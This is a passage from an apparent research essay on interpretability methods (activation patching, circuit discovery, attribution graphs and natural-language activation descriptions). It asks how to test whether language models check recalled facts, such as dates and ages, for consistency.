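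Now suppose that researchers run the network on the input 1 and patch in the activation from the input 3, only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. This raises each of those units by 1, giving (2, 1, 1) and an output of 3. The patch took its information from a unit the output never uses and changed the output through a unit that is normally inactive. The result could still be mistaken for evidence that the network stores its input along this direction.

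Optimised methods may be especially likely to find such routes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted pathways in language models, then used Geiger and colleagues' alignment method. The planted pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but on one task, 81 to 100% of the method's successes depended mainly on them. These pathways were artificial, so the figure doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that some researchers also consider effects of this kind meaningful.

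As a safeguard for the written version of the Lovelace test, researchers can run all four sentences as ordinary text and see whether the component responds as it did to the patches. They can't make this comparison for facts the model recalls from memory, so a positive result is harder to trust there, even though that is where it would be most interesting.

### Circuits and graphs that leave things out

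The choice of method affects which components researchers test. When Li and Subramani's two methods were applied to the same task, the circuits they found overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between circuits that one method found for different tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, and 14 of these were whole MLP layers. If a supposed checking circuit consisted mostly of such components, removing it could cause contradictions simply by damaging the model.

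The addition circuit was an exception. Removing the components found only in that circuit cut accuracy on addition by 95%, compared with 25% on other tasks. A check on ages and dates might be similarly specialised, since it also involves arithmetic.

The circuit that researchers find can also depend on which prompts they compare. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by patching in both directions, from the original prompt to the altered one and vice versa. When the prompts differed only in whether a word was singular or plural, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. When the task was to choose a name and the prompts differed more, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

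Attribution graphs, which trace an answer back through a model's features, didn't give a satisfying explanation for most of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. They can also miss a check because they treat the model's attention patterns as fixed. They can trace what a head copied but not why it attended where it did, and a consistency head makes its comparison in the step that determines where it attends.

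Researchers can still use the graphs to choose what to test. Lindsey and colleagues often found features in late layers that lower the score of the word the model is about to write. For example, one lowers the score of "Austin" after a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suspect that these features regulate confidence but aren't sure. To test whether the "Austin" feature is part of a check, researchers could vary the state the model has inferred (Texas or California) and the city it is about to name (Austin or Sacramento). If the feature lowers "Austin" equally for both states, it isn't comparing the city with the state.

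Some newer tools describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences, and might produce a sentence saying that the model had noticed conflicting dates. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, warn that such descriptions can contain invented details. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. When the researchers edited a description to change a model's planned rhyme and converted it back into activations, the edit worked only about half the time. A description of a conflict would be a good reason to run the agreement test, but couldn't replace it.

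### Results that would count against each view

It would be evidence against the separate-recall view if a component responded to agreement between two facts that the model itself had recalled, and removing that component made contradictions more frequent. Both results would have to hold for many kinds of fact, because the view allows for a few specialised comparisons, like the one between a banana and its colour. A negative result wouldn't prove the view, since the model could have a check that the experiment missed.

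Evidence that different computations use separate copies of the same fact would count against the shared-format view. Suppose researchers changed Lovelace's death year in the supposed shared encoding, and the model gave the new year when asked, but a component that compares her age with her dates still responded as if she had died in 1852. That component must have used another copy of the date. If this happened with most kinds of fact, there would be little reason to say that facts pass through a common format. A $D$ of zero wouldn't count against the shared-format view, because a model can share facts between computations without comparing them.

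The self-evaluation view predicts a signal that depends on the combination of question and answer. Researchers could test this with two equally obscure people whose ages at death the model has stored, 36 for one and 46 for the other, by presenting each age as the answer for each person. If the signal reflected only how familiar the person was and how common the age was, those two effects would add and $D$ would be zero, which would count against the view. Even if $D$ were large, finding that removing the signal never changed the model's statements about its answers would count against the view, or at least against the claim that the model uses the signal.

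Even a signal that passed might reflect only whether an answer fits its question. To find out whether it also depends on a second fact, researchers could change the death year that the model recalls while keeping the question and the proposed age the same. If the signal didn't change, it wouldn't reflect a check of the age against the dates.
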